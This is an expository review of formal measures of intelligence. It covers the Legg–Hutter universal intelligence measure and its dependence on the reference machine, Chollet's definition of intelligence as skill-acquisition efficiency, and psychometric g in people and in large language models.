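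The measure is also precise enough for mathematicians to prove theorems about it, including some that count against it. Because it weights environments unequally, the no-free-lunch theorems do not apply to it directly.

Legg and Hutter add that their measure ranks simple agents sensibly. An agent that acts at random scores low because it cannot exploit any pattern. The chess computer Deep Blue also scores low. It does very well at chess, but the chess environment has only a small weight, and Deep Blue fails in simpler environments.

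A basic learning agent does better than both. It records the average reward that has followed each action after each observation. It takes the action with the highest average 90 per cent of the time and a random one otherwise. This lets it exploit simple regularities in many environments, though it misses others. For example, one environment gives a reward only when the agent's action differs from its previous one. The best strategy is to alternate between the two actions, but the basic agent cannot discover this because it keeps no record of its previous action. A version that also takes its last two actions, observations and rewards into account can discover the strategy.

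That version in turn fails in an environment with a playground slide. Resting at the bottom in cycle k earns 2^(−k−4). Climbing earns nothing, but the agent slides down in the next cycle, and sliding in cycle k earns 2^(−k). An agent that always rests earns 1/32 + 1/64 + 1/128 and so on, totaling 1/16. One that alternates between climbing and sliding earns 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 and so on, totaling 1/3. An agent that considers only the next reward will usually rest, while one that looks two rewards ahead will climb. Each improvement makes the agent more capable in the ordinary sense and also raises its universal intelligence.

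These comparisons are informal and rest on the claim that each agent does at least as well as the one before in nearly all environments. Legg and Hutter concede that this is usually hard to establish for more complex agents. They do not know where a person would rank. Much of the human brain is specialised for information from the human senses, and they suggest that some learning algorithms might score higher.

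### Changing the reference machine

In the example with two environments, another reference machine might need 5 bits for the first and 3 bits for the second. Agent A would then score 0.9/32 + 0.2/8 ≈ 0.053, and agent B 0.5/32 + 1.0/8 ≈ 0.141. B would now be the more intelligent, although neither the agents nor their rewards have changed.

Changing the machine does limited harm to prediction because it raises the complexity of any sequence by at most the length of a program that translates between the two machines. If that program is 100 bits long, the bound on the total error rises by at most 100 × ln 2, or about 69, and the predictions still converge to the truth.

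Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that a different machine could change how agents rank, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machines were simple. Two years later, in *Bias and No Free Lunch in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, Bill Hibbard argued that the measure could be unbiased only if the choice of machine was restricted. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how much the choice can matter when it is unrestricted. They constructed two priors, each of which gives some weight to every computable environment and so qualifies as universal. They discounted future rewards, which the 2007 paper did not, but an agent's score is still between 0 and 1.

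### The indifference prior

The first prior makes all agents equally intelligent. It applies to an agent with a finite lifetime of m cycles, after which rewards no longer matter. Suppose the agent has two actions, 0 and 1.

Leike and Hutter modify an ordinary reference machine so that every program must begin with m extra bits, one for each cycle. If a cycle's bit is 0, the machine passes the agent's action to the rest of the program unchanged. If it is 1, the machine passes on the other action instead.

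With a lifetime of one cycle, a program that rewards only action 1 now has two versions. The version that begins with 0 rewards action 1, and the version that begins with 1 rewards action 0. They are equally long, so they have the same weight, and either action has the same expected reward. With a longer lifetime, there are 2^m versions of each program, one for every way of swapping the actions, and they cancel in the same way. The agent's choices don't affect its expected reward, so every agent has the same score, which is also the highest possible.

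Leike and Hutter call this machine unnatural because its shortest program is longer than m bits. The construction also depends on the agent's lifetime, because any actions after cycle m matter again.

### The dogmatic prior

The second prior can make AIXI imitate almost any agent. Leike and Hutter start with a computable policy, which is a rule for choosing actions that a program can follow, such as "do nothing". They also use an ordinary universal mixture, ξ, which is a weighted combination of all computable environments. They then define a new environment, ν, that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent obeys the policy. The first time the agent disobeys, ν gives it a reward of 0 forever, which they call hell.

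They then define a new mixture,

ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ,

where ε is a small positive number. Every computable environment still has some weight in ξ′ because it has some weight in ξ.

While the agent obeys, ν and ξ produce the same observations and rewards with the same probabilities, so the agent's probability for ν stays at 1/(1 + ε) and its probability for ξ stays at ε/(1 + ε). If ε is 0.01, the agent is about 99 per cent sure that disobedience leads to hell. Even if disobeying earned the maximum reward of 1 under ξ, its expected reward would be only 0.01/1.01, or about 0.0099. The agent will therefore obey as long as it expects obedience to earn more than 0.01. It never finds out whether hell exists, because it would have to disobey to find out.

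Suppose the agent earns a point for each bit it predicts correctly, and the policy gets only one bit in three right. Tossing a coin would get half right. AIXI with a dogmatic prior for this policy will keep getting one in three, because a reward of ⅓ is well above ε.

AIXI differs from a pure predictor because it receives a different kind of evidence. A pure predictor observes the next symbol whatever it predicted, so the data eventually correct a bad prior. AIXI observes only the consequences of the actions it takes, so it learns to predict the rewards of its own policy but may never learn what rewards another policy would have produced.

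### Stupid AIXIs and clever idlers

Three results about universal intelligence follow. One is that AIXI can score as close as one likes to the minimum if its prior comes from one machine and the measure uses another. To show this, Leike and Hutter start with an agent that minimises its expected reward. Because of discounting, rewards beyond some cycle k hardly affect the score, so a computable policy can come very close to the minimum by storing this agent's first k actions in a table. A dogmatic prior for that policy then makes AIXI follow it. (A similar table of AIXI's own first actions would score close to the maximum, much as in Block's thought experiment.)

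The same thing can happen if AIXI stays the same and the measure changes. Suppose AIXI's first action is to go left. Leike and Hutter construct an environment in which an agent that starts this way earns a reward of 0 forever, while an agent that starts with any other action earns 1 forever. If this environment has 99.9 per cent of the weight, AIXI scores at most 0.001, and any agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999.

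Finally, for any computable policy, one can choose a machine on which it scores as close as one likes to the highest score any agent can get on that machine. For example, with a dogmatic prior for "do nothing", doing nothing is almost the most intelligent policy possible. The highest score on such a machine may itself be low.

Hutter had proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This property does not depend on weights, but it does not show that AIXI is better than other agents, because Leike and Hutter prove that every policy has it. For any two policies that act differently at some point, some computable environment gives one of them the maximum reward from then on and the other nothing.

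These theorems do not settle whether AIXI would behave badly on a machine chosen for ordinary reasons. They do show that universality alone does not justify the choice of machine, and that Υ needs a further argument for a particular machine or class of machines.

### Looking for a better machine

The obvious requirement is that the machine should be simple. Legg and Hutter suggested limiting the number of internal states and symbols it uses. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to identify natural machines, counting a machine as more natural if others could simulate it using short translating programs. His method needed a stable set of weights for the machines, and he found that none exists.

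Another idea is to choose a reference machine and accept only machines with short translating programs to and from it. This would exclude some contrived cases, but Leike and Hutter object that one must still choose the reference machine. Their figures also suggest that the dogmatic machine could pass this test. With ε = 0.01, it needs at most 7 extra bits to run a program written for the ordinary machine. The translating program in the other direction is longer because it has to describe the policy, but a policy such as "do nothing" has a very short description.

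Symmetry is a more promising restriction. In 2013, Shane Legg and Joel Veness proposed giving each environment the same weight as its mirror image, in which high rewards become low and low rewards become high. An agent that ignores its rewards, such as one that acts at random or does nothing, behaves the same way in both, so its results cancel out and it scores ½ on a scale from 0 to 1. This keeps idle agents from scoring near the top. But changing the machine can still shift weight from one mirrored pair to another, and so change how other agents rank.

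AIXI can be improved by making it explore more, as Tor Lattimore did in 2013 with an agent called BayesExp. In any computable environment, the average gap between BayesExp's expected future reward and the best available from its current position shrinks to zero, whatever the reference machine. This guarantee is weaker than it seems, because an agent can satisfy it by falling into an inescapable trap, where the best available reward is low and easy to obtain. BayesExp also has to take actions that it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous. Even with a better agent, the measure of intelligence still depends on the reference machine.

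AIXI's difficulty disappears in environments where an agent can always recover from its mistakes, provided its foresight grows without limit. An agent with a universal prior then eventually does as well as possible. Dogmatic priors work because the agent believes a single mistake could be permanent.

### The weight of simple environments

Changing the reference machine does not remove the preference for simple environments. Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, objects that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet performance in the few simpler ones determines almost the whole score. If the rules of a game took 500 bits to describe, perfect play would add at most 2⁻⁵⁰⁰, or about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵¹, to an agent's score. Legg and Hutter rely on this effect when they give Deep Blue a low score. But the same effect gives a person almost no credit for mastering chess,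 law or surgery, unless that ability also helps in simple environments.

The figure of 100 is not exact. Because the weights of all environments sum to at most 1, the environments beyond some level of complexity must have very little total weight, but that level depends on the machine. For example, on a machine whose programs must all begin with 101 extra bits, no environment has a complexity of 100 bits or fewer.

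Alexander proposes comparing agents by an election in which the environments are the voters. Each environment votes for the agent that earns more reward in it, regardless of the margin. By Arrow's impossibility theorem, an election with finitely many voters and at least three options can meet two conditions only if a single voter always decides the outcome. The conditions are that an option always wins when every voter prefers it, and that the choice between two options depends only on how voters rank those two. Alexander's elections have three options: either agent may be more intelligent, or the two may be equally intelligent. With infinitely many voters, however, other systems can meet both conditions.

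These systems use a free ultrafilter, a mathematical object that specifies which sets of environments are large enough to win the vote. For any set of environments, either that set or the set of all the others wins, and the overlap of any two winning sets also wins. Alexander can then prove general facts about intelligence. For example, if A is more intelligent than A′ and B is more intelligent than B′, then an agent that becomes A or B depending on its first observation is more intelligent than one that becomes A′ or B′ in the same way.

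Mathematicians can prove that free ultrafilters exist, but nobody can give an explicit example of one, so the comparison is useless for calculation. Its results also depend on which ultrafilter one chooses, which means Alexander replaces one arbitrary choice with another. He accepts this and suggests that different choices might measure different kinds of intelligence.

### Attempts at a practical test

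Kolmogorov complexity is incomputable, so nobody can calculate Υ exactly. Legg and Hutter do not consider this a flaw in the definition. They compare Υ to randomness, which mathematicians define as the absence of any significant regularity, although no one can check a sequence for every regularity. If the definition of randomness were a fixed list of checks, someone could construct a patterned sequence that passed them all.

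They outline a test that would generate programs at random, use each as an environment, and combine the agent's rewards. The test could replace Kolmogorov complexity with a measure by Leonid Levin, which a computer can calculate and which takes into account a program's running time as well as its length. Instead of generating programs at random, a tester might go through them from shortest to longest, since the short ones contribute the most. The tester would then have to wipe the agent's memory after each program, or the agent could learn the order and anticipate the next environment.

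José Hernández-Orallo had already developed a related test, the C-Test, in the late 1990s. It asks for the next or missing letter in a sequence and uses Levin's measure to grade the questions. The sequence a, d, g, j has a complexity of 9, and the next letter is m. The sequence a, a, z, c, y, e, x has a complexity of 12. It alternates between two simpler sequences, one running backwards (a, z, y, x) and one skipping every other letter (a, c, e), so the next letter is g. Each question has one answer that is much simpler than the alternatives, which makes the choice of machine less important. Legg and Hutter call the results from human test-takers intuitively reasonable. Their main criticism is that the test only covers prediction and similar kinds of inference, since a person's answers do not affect what happens next.

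In *Measuring Universal Intelligence* (2010), Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe proposed a test that includes interaction with an environment. The examiner can stop it at any time and still have an estimate, which becomes more accurate as the test runs longer. Legg and Veness built a working prototype for *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2013). It generates environments as random programs in a very small programming language, and they used it to compare several learning agents. The language serves as the reference machine, so a different language could produce a different ranking.

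## Intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills

Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, he argues that skill alone is no evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce as much skill as they like by building in what they know about a task, as Deep Blue's engineers did with chess, or by supplying unlimited data.

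His extreme example of gaining skill through data is a hash table, a structure in which a program can look up stored items very quickly. A developer could fill one with game positions, each paired with a good move. When a new position comes up, the program finds the most similar stored position and plays its move. If the stored positions are close enough together, the program always finds a near match and can master any game that the developer can sample this densely. But it hardly generalises, and a change in the rules would make the table useless.

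The amount of data needed rises steeply with the complexity of the game. A table that distinguishes ten values of each number needs 1,000 entries if three numbers describe a position, and ten billion if ten numbers do. Real programs use data more efficiently than this, but Chollet criticises some of them on similar grounds. OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in 2019, had practised for the equivalent of 45,000 years. It could play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 of the more than 100 characters, and Chollet reports that players below championship level found reliable ways to beat it within days of its public release.

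In *On a measure of intelligence*, the logician Gurevich (2024) discusses the theory through a conversation with a former student, Quisani. He quotes Chollet's remark that intelligence is a process and skill is its output. Quisani replies that intelligence sounds more like a capacity, and that the process Chollet has in mind must be acquiring skill. By either definition, a finished chess program can be highly skilled without being intelligent.

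### From local to extreme generalisation

Chollet grades systems by how unfamiliar a situation they can handle. Programs that never encounter a new situation, such as one that plays noughts and crosses, get the lowest grade.

*Local generalisation* means handling new cases from a familiar source after seeing many examples from it, as the cat-and-dog program does. Chollet wrote in 2019 that machine learning had concentrated on this kind of generalisation since the 1950s.

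*Broad generalisation* means handling a whole category of related tasks without further human help, including situations that nobody foresaw. Examples would be a robot that can make coffee in any kitchen and a car that can drive itself anywhere a person could drive it. *Extreme generalisation* means handling entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. People do this when they learn to fly aircraft or write software, which their ancestors never had to do. In 2019 Chollet knew of no non-biological system capable of extreme generalisation.

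A second distinction is whether a task is new only to the machine or also to its developers. A tutor who has seen an exam paper can drill a student in the right methods without revealing any questions, and the student's high mark is then partly the tutor's work. Developers can do the same for a machine. Chollet therefore treats them as part of the system, and speaks of *developer-aware generalisation* only when a task is new to them as well. A test that developers can study in advance cannot measure this properly, even if the machine has never encountered the questions.

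### The formal set-up

Chollet's formal model separates the system that learns from the program that performs the task. A *task* presents situations, receives responses, and returns a score and other feedback. An *intelligent system* produces a *skill program*, which responds to the situations.

In the training phase, the skill program responds to situations, and the intelligent system uses the results to update itself and write a better skill program. In the evaluation phase that follows, the last skill program may keep a memory of its own, but the intelligent system can no longer intervene. Skill is defined as the score in this second phase.

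If the task is a board game, the situations are positions and the responses are moves. For a neural network that learns the game, the intelligent system is the training algorithm and the skill program is the trained network. For Deep Blue, the intelligent system was largely its team of engineers. The model fits people less well, because they keep learning while they perform a task.

### The measure, term by term

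Chollet calls the sequence of situations, responses and feedback during training a *curriculum*. His measure of a system's intelligence is

I = average over tasks T in the scope of [ w_T Σ_C p_C × GD / (P + E) ].

The scope is a chosen set of tasks, and w_T is the value one places on reaching a required score on task T. The sum covers every curriculum C from which the system learns to reach that score, each weighted by its probability, p_C. GD is generalisation difficulty, P is priors and E is experience.

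Kolmogorov complexity measures information in bits. Let S be the shortest program that reaches the required score in the evaluation, and K(S) its length. K(S | Z) is the length of the shortest program that produces S given Z as input, so it is small if Z contains most of the information in S. Let M₀ be the system's state before training.

Generalisation difficulty is

GD = K(S | R, M₀) / K(S),

where R is the shortest program that does as well as possible on the training situations. GD is the fraction of the solution that neither R nor the system's starting knowledge supplies. If a driver practises only on dry roads and the evaluation is on ice, R leaves out much of what the driver needs, and GD is high. If the evaluation only repeats the practice, GD is close to 0. The hash table scores poorly for this reason, since its training covers almost everything that can come up.

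Priors are the fraction of the solution that the system has at the start:

P = [K(S) − K(S | M₀)] / K(S).

Experience is the relevant information that the system receives during training:

E = Σ_t [K(S | M_t) − K(S | M_t, d_t)] / K(S),

where M_t is the system's state at step t and d_t is the data it receives then. Information counts only if it bears on the solution and the system does not already have it. If the system fails to retain a lesson, the same lesson counts again the next time.

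Suppose two systems, A and B, reach the same score on a task whose shortest solution is 100 bits long. Both start with 20 of these bits, so P is 0.2 for each, and the lessons contain the other 80. R and the starting knowledge together leave 60 bits unexplained, so GD is 0.6. A retains every lesson the first time, while B retains nothing until its fifth time through the same lessons, when it retains everything.

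| | Final skill | GD | P | E | GD / (P + E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | same | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.60 |
| System B | same | 0.6 | 0.2 | 4.0 | 0.14 |

A is about four times as intelligent as B on this measure, although a test of skill could not tell them apart.

Now suppose that programmers build 90 of the 100 bits into a third system, which learns the other ten the first time. Its priors are 0.9 and its experience is 0.1, so the denominator is 1.0, the same as A's. The system lacks only ten bits at the start, so its GD is at most 0.1, and so is its score. Built-in knowledge lowers this system's score by leaving less to generalise, rather than by raising the denominator as B's slow learning does.

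The formula counts information but not computing time or energy. Chollet notes that one could add both, along with the risks a system takes while it learns.

### Human tasks and human priors

Anyone who uses this measure to compare systems has to specify the tasks. Chollet chooses the tasks that people can learn, because human abilities are the only broad example of general intelligence that we know well. He argues that even human intelligence is specialised. For example, people who look at a map of towns can draw a route through all of them that is close to the shortest possible, but when they try to find the longest route, they do worse than a program that goes to the farthest unvisited town each time.

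Chollet interprets the no-free-lunch theorems in the same way. Since learning requires a bias, a mind with no priors could learn nothing. In his view, people can learn because the assumptions they are born with fit the world they live in. Those assumptions do not restrict an otherwise universal learning ability. The theorems support the general claim that learning needs assumptions, but not any claim about which assumptions people have or whether they are born with them.

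For that, Chollet turns to developmental psychology. Kinzler and Spelke (2007), in *Core systems in human cognition*, draw on studies of infants, other primates, and children and adults in different cultures. They conclude that human knowledge rests on at least four systems, which represent objects, agents, numbers and geometrical forms. Chollet adopts these four kinds of *core knowledge*:

- Objects hold together, continue to exist when something hides them, and affect one another by contact.
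- Agents have goals and act to achieve them.
- Small numbers of things can be compared, added and subtracted.
- Space has distances, directions and shapes, and one thing can be inside another.

People cannot set this knowledge aside for a test, so a fair comparison has to account for it. Chollet therefore recommends test problems that require only core knowledge, not things people learn later, such as a language or historical facts. Developers can then give a machine the same starting knowledge. Chollet built the ARC tests on this principle. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which describes the latest of them, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

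The list of four systems is not settled. Kinzler and Spelke suggested a possible fifth, for representing social partners, and Spelke (2023), in *Précis of What Babies Know*, counts six. Margolis and Laurence (2024), in *Concepts, core knowledge, and the rationalism–empiricism debate*, support innate concepts but find even six systems too confining. If a tester leaves out relevant priors that people have, the test will overstate how efficiently they learn.

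Others question whether core knowledge is innate. Moore and Lewkowicz (2024) object that Spelke treats it as a product of evolution without explaining how it develops in the individual child. *Modeling infant object perception as program induction* (2023) accepts that converging evidence supports a core system for objects, but raises the possibility that a general learner could acquire the same representations from little data. Such a learner would still need some inductive bias, so this would not contradict the no-free-lunch theorems. But part of what Chollet counts as priors would then be experience from the first few months of life.

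### Is the human scope necessary?

Chollet's choice of human tasks makes the measure less general than it might be. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, calls it somewhat anthropocentric. The same formula can give a different ranking when the scope changes. Suppose A scores 0.6 on a human task and 0.2 on a task suited to bats, while B scores 0.3 on the human task and 0.9 on the bat task. A ranks higher over the human task alone, but B ranks higher over both.

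But one can keep the definition and change its scope. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence in humans and machines* (2022) adopts learning efficiency because it is not specific to humans, and also applies it to animals with built-in skills. In *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence*, Pfister and Jud (2025) keep Chollet's distinction between skill and intelligence but extend the scope to other worlds. They consider an agent more intelligent if it can achieve more diverse goals, in more diverse worlds, more efficiently and with less knowledge. This avoids a human standard, but someone still has to decide which worlds to include and how to measure their diversity.

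Chollet answers that a test has to start from some scope, and that a human one suits researchers who want to build human-like AI. This is a reasonable defence for that purpose, but it gives no reason to think that a low-scoring system lacks intelligence of some other kind.

### Can anyone calculate it?

Nobody can calculate the measure exactly, because it depends on Kolmogorov complexity. Gurevich adds that the choice of programming language matters more for this measure than for complexity itself. Changing the language shifts complexities by at most a constant, but generalisation difficulty is a ratio, and adding a constant to both the numerator and the denominator can change it greatly. If the numerator is 1 bit and the denominator is 100, the difficulty is 0.01, which is close to the minimum. In a language where every program needs another million bits, the same task has a difficulty of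 1,000,001/1,000,100, or about 0.9999, which is close to the maximum.

Quisani suggests carefully choosing one language with as little built-in information as possible. Gurevich agrees that this would work in principle, but points out that no program can even estimate the complexity of every string to within a fixed number of bits. Subtracting the maximum error from such an estimate would give a guaranteed minimum for the string's complexity, which would lead to the same contradiction as computing the complexity exactly.

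Gurevich does not think this refutes the theory. Chollet proves no theorems with the formula, and in Gurevich's view the approach does not really depend on it. Researchers can still use the definition for rough comparisons. If two systems have similar priors and experience, the one that does better on new tasks has learned more efficiently. But the formula gives no practical way to weigh one quantity against another, for example to decide how much extra practice would offset a given amount of built-in knowledge.

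### Counting experience after pre-training

Even rough comparisons require some idea of how much experience each system has had. This is difficult to estimate for modern AI models because developers first train them on a huge and varied collection of data, a stage known as pre-training. When such a model learns a new task from three examples, counting only those three understates its experience.

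*General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (Marosi and Antal, 2026) shows how large the hidden part can be. The researchers trained chess models on records of games but withheld the training signal for replies to check, so the models saw these moves but were not corrected for predicting them badly. When the signal was restored, the models reached the required level of skill with less than 1 per cent of the data that a new model needed, or 3.1 to 7.5 per cent counting a short warm-up that contained none of the withheld signal.

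Marosi and Antal also made an artificial rule by scrambling the labels of the correct moves. New models learned the real and scrambled rules about equally fast, but the pre-trained models needed 2.4 to 16 times as much data for the scrambled rule as for the real one, so the saving was not just a general improvement in learning. The pre-trained models had evidently picked up information about check from the rest of the game records. A tester who counted only the data with the restored signal would have missed most of the relevant experience.

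In other cases it is unclear whether pre-training is experience at all. *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) describes a network trained only on artificial sequences, each from a newly generated "language". This was meant to give the network a prior about what languages can be like, similar to the one a child brings to its first language. The trained network could then pick up patterns in natural text from the text in its input. The training was experience for the network but supplied a prior for the task. Because the trained network also learns, it does not fit well into Chollet's division between a system that learns and a skill program that performs.

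Counting the same information as priors rather than experience leaves their sum in the formula unchanged, but it affects generalisation difficulty. System A scored 0.6 when the count began before its lessons. If the tester instead begins counting after A has learned 70 of the 80 bits, A starts with 90 bits and needs only ten more. Its priors are then 0.9, its experience is 0.1 and its generalisation difficulty is at most 0.1. Its score falls to 0.1 or less, although the system and its lessons are the same.

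A tester could avoid this by always starting at birth for a person and before any training for a machine. But it is impossible to add up an adult's relevant experience since birth, and nearly impossible to do so for a model trained on much of the internet. Chollet instead proposes using tasks so new that earlier experience contains little information about them beyond core knowledge. This removes most of the counting if the tasks really are that new. Marosi and Antal's results are a reason for caution, because their models learned a good deal about check from games in which they had no direct training on it.

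### Is fast learning the same as intelligence?

Chen objects that learning efficiency doesn't match the ordinary meaning of intelligence. Many studies find that children learn better than adults, which on this definition would imply that people become less intelligent as they grow up. A defender of Chollet could reply that adults know more but are not necessarily more intelligent, and that children do not learn everything more efficiently than adults do. Still, few people would call a typical six-year-old more intelligent than a typical adult, so the definition may require us to use the word differently.

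Chen also argues that AI systems would score far higher than people on Chollet's measure, because they can memorise hundreds of thousands of items in a short time. This objection is weaker, because Chollet's formula measures information rather than time, and a task that requires only memorising has almost no generalisation difficulty.

Chen also asks which of two students is more intelligent: one who learns quickly at first but slows down after mastering 90 per cent of the material, or one who starts slowly but is faster from that point on. Chollet's formula gives an answer for any required score, but it may rank the first student higher if that score is 80 per cent and the second higher if it is 99. Whoever sets the required score can therefore affect the ranking.

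Gurevich doubts that the "sprawling intuitive notion" of intelligence reduces to efficiency in acquiring skills, though he accepts that such efficiency is one manifestation of it. The computer scientist Leslie Valiant, asked for his opinion, told Gurevich that Chollet has a model, but that it is unclear which real-world phenomenon the model describes. He thinks that no model is likely to match everything people mean by intelligence, but that some aspects, such as what IQ tests measure, seem inseparable from it.

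## Intelligence as a general factor behind correlated abilities

Psychologists in Spearman's tradition begin with test results instead of a definition of intelligence. In 1904, Spearman reported that scores on different mental tests correlate, and he explained the correlation by a single general factor, *g*. His explanation is one of the oldest for why competence in one task is evidence of competence in another, and it rests on more than a century of data, nearly all of it from people.

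### The pattern in people

A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly, and a correlation of 0 means that they have no tendency to do so. When every test in a collection correlates positively with every other, psychologists call the pattern a *positive manifold*. There is no obvious reason to expect this pattern. Time spent reading is time not spent on number puzzles, so some skills might have come at the expense of others.

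*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) puts the average correlation between human cognitive tests at about 0.45 to 0.50. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reviews evidence that these positive correlations recur across tests, populations and cultures. Researchers have also reported a general factor in mice, dogs and orangutans.

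### Extracting a factor from three tests

Suppose that a large group of people takes tests of vocabulary, arithmetic and visual puzzles, with these correlations:

| | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Arithmetic | 0.56 | 1 | 0.42 |
| Puzzles | 0.48 | 0.42 | 1 |

The simplest model treats each score as a mixture of *g* and something specific to the test:

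score on test i = λᵢ g + eᵢ.

All scores are on a scale with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The number λᵢ is the test's *loading*, or its correlation with *g*. The remainder, eᵢ, covers specific skills and luck, and has no correlation with *g* or with the remainder of any other test. The correlation between two tests is then the product of their loadings. The vocabulary loading follows from the three correlations:

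λ² = (0.56 × 0.48) / 0.42 = 0.64, so λ = 0.8.

Dividing 0.56 and 0.48 by 0.8 gives loadings of 0.7 for arithmetic and 0.6 for puzzles. The square of a loading is the proportion of the test's variance that *g* accounts for. The three squares, 0.64, 0.49 and 0.36, average about 0.50, so *g* accounts for about half of the variance in this small battery.

Many studies instead use principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the scores that captures as much of their total variance as possible. For the same table, the first component accounts for 66 per cent, more than the factor does, because it also includes some of what is specific to each test. The percentage also depends on the number of tests. Even if three tests were uncorrelated, the first component would account for a third of the variance. Percentages from different studies are therefore only roughly comparable. For human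 tests, Krakauer gives a range of 40 to 60 per cent for the first component, and Ilić and Gignac give 40 to 50 per cent for the general factor.

Checking whether the model is right takes at least four tests, because three loadings can reproduce most sets of three positive correlations. If a fourth test, of memory, has a loading of 0.5, the model requires it to correlate at 0.40 with vocabulary, 0.35 with arithmetic and 0.30 with puzzles. If its correlation with puzzles were 0.60 instead, the memory and puzzle tests would have to share something besides *g*.

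Real batteries contain many such clusters. In 1993 the psychologist John Carroll surveyed the factor studies and arranged abilities in a hierarchy, with *g* at the top, broad abilities such as acquired knowledge and reasoning about new problems in the middle, and narrow skills at the bottom. Psychologists later combined this hierarchy with earlier work by Raymond Cattell and John Horn to form Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory.

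### What g predicts

*g* seems to depend little on which tests a psychologist chooses. Krakauer cites a 2004 study of several batteries that were built independently and meant to measure different abilities. Their general factors correlated at more than 0.95, so people who ranked high on one battery's factor also ranked high on the others'.

Krakauer also describes *g* as a strong predictor of educational attainment, job performance and health, citing work by Linda Gottfredson, though critics such as Robert Sternberg argue that it neglects practical intelligence. These predictions hold on average over many people. If *g* had a correlation of 0.5 with school results, for example, it would account for a quarter of the variance in them, and plenty of pupils with average *g* would outperform pupils with higher *g*. A useful predictor also need not be a cause, since a weighted average of test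 scores would predict school results equally well whatever had made the tests correlate.

### Several ways to get the same correlations

Krakauer separates psychometric *g*, the statistical pattern, from psychological *g*, a real capacity in the mind that produces it. Hardly anyone disputes the pattern. Spearman thought the capacity was a kind of mental energy. Arthur Jensen later connected it with the speed or efficiency of the brain, and other researchers connected it with a particular network of brain regions. On all of these accounts, tests correlate because they draw on the same capacity.

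In 1916 Godfrey Thomson showed that no such thing is necessary. Suppose that the mind has 10,000 small processes, which vary from person to person independently of one another, and that each test draws on a random sample of them. Vocabulary uses 6,400, arithmetic 4,900 and puzzles 3,600. On average, vocabulary and arithmetic will share 10,000 × 0.64 × 0.49 = 3,136 processes. If every process counts equally, the correlation between the two tests is

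3,136 / √(6,400 × 4,900) = 0.56.

The same calculation gives 0.48 for vocabulary and puzzles and 0.42 for arithmetic and puzzles. These correlations match those in the table, so a factor analysis would again find a *g* that accounts for half of the variance, even though nothing in this mind is general. Thomson's account can also explain why different batteries agree so well, since two large batteries would each sample most of the processes.

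Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed another explanation, mutualism, in 2006. Abilities start out independent but help one another to grow, as when reading enlarges a child's vocabulary and a larger vocabulary makes reading easier. In a simplified version, each of three abilities ends up at its own natural limit plus one-fifth of the sum of the other two. If Anna's natural limit for vocabulary is 18 points higher than Ben's and their other limits are equal, she will end up 20 points ahead in vocabulary and 5 points ahead in both arithmetic and puzzles. If the natural limits are independent and equally variable across the population, the final correlation between any two abilities is exactly 0.5. In this model, *g* results from development and is not present at birth.

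Process overlap theory, which Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway published in 2016, is closer to Thomson's idea. They distinguish specialised processes, such as those for handling words, from executive processes, such as controlling attention, which many different tests require. For example, if there are three independent executive processes and each of three tests depends on a different pair, any two tests have one process in common. If the executive processes contribute equally and specialised processes are left out, the correlation between any two tests is 0.5. Factor analysis will then produce a general factor, even though no process contributes to all three tests.

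Kovacs and Conway add that executive processes act as a bottleneck. A person whose attention fails on half the questions in a vocabulary test can get at most half of them right, however many words he knows. This would explain Detterman and Daniel's 1989 finding that tests correlate most strongly among people with low scores.

Correlations between test scores cannot settle which account is right, because every account can produce the same correlations. Other evidence might settle it, for example from training one ability and checking whether the rest improve. Until then, the existence of *g* supports the claim that a person's competence in one test is evidence of competence in others, but it doesn't show that a single capacity is responsible.

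### Differences between people, not range of abilities

Because *g* reflects only differences within a group, its share of the variance would stay the same if everyone gained ten points on every test. A hundred identical copies of a brilliant person would have no *g* factor, because factor analysis depends on differences between people's scores.

Suppose a hundred pocket calculators, identical except for processor speed, take timed tests of addition, multiplication and square roots. The faster calculators will score higher on all three tests, so the correlations between the tests will be close to 1. The general factor will account for nearly all of the variance, a far larger share than any psychologist has found in people, even though the calculators can only do arithmetic.

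This makes *g* different in kind from the measures of Legg and Hutter or Chollet, which score a single agent. It also means that finding a general factor among AI models doesn't show that any of them has artificial general intelligence (AGI) in the usual sense. In 2024 Gignac and Eva Szodorai proposed using the term AGI for the correlations themselves, so that weak systems could have it as well as strong ones, but few others use it this way.

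### A general factor in AI models

Psychologists and computer scientists have applied the same methods to large language models, treating each model as a test-taker and each benchmark (a standard set of questions) as a test.

Ilić and Gignac's published study uses March 2024 scores from Hugging Face, a public repository of AI models. Many of the 3,862 models were close copies of others, so Ilić and Gignac reduced the sample to 591. The twelve tests covered reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialist knowledge. All 66 correlations between pairs of tests were positive, with an average of 0.73, and the general factor accounted for 65.6 per cent of the variance. Both figures are higher than in people.

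Part of the difference comes from the tests. Models do not get tired, so researchers can give them hundreds or thousands of questions, which reduces the effect of luck. The average correlation was 0.63 on the six shortest tests. The battery was also narrow. It had no tests of spatial ability, memory span or speed, and some of its tests were nearly interchangeable, with a correlation of 0.97 between European and American history. But Ilić and Gignac point out that even the verbal parts of a standard human intelligence test correlate with each other at only 0.55 to 0.60.

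They expected four narrower factors below the general one, as in CHC theory, but that factor model failed. They found only one narrower factor, which combined reading and knowledge. They also leave open whether the general factor represents intelligence or merely achievement, meaning what a model has learned from its training. Chollet's distinction between intelligence and skill raises the same question.

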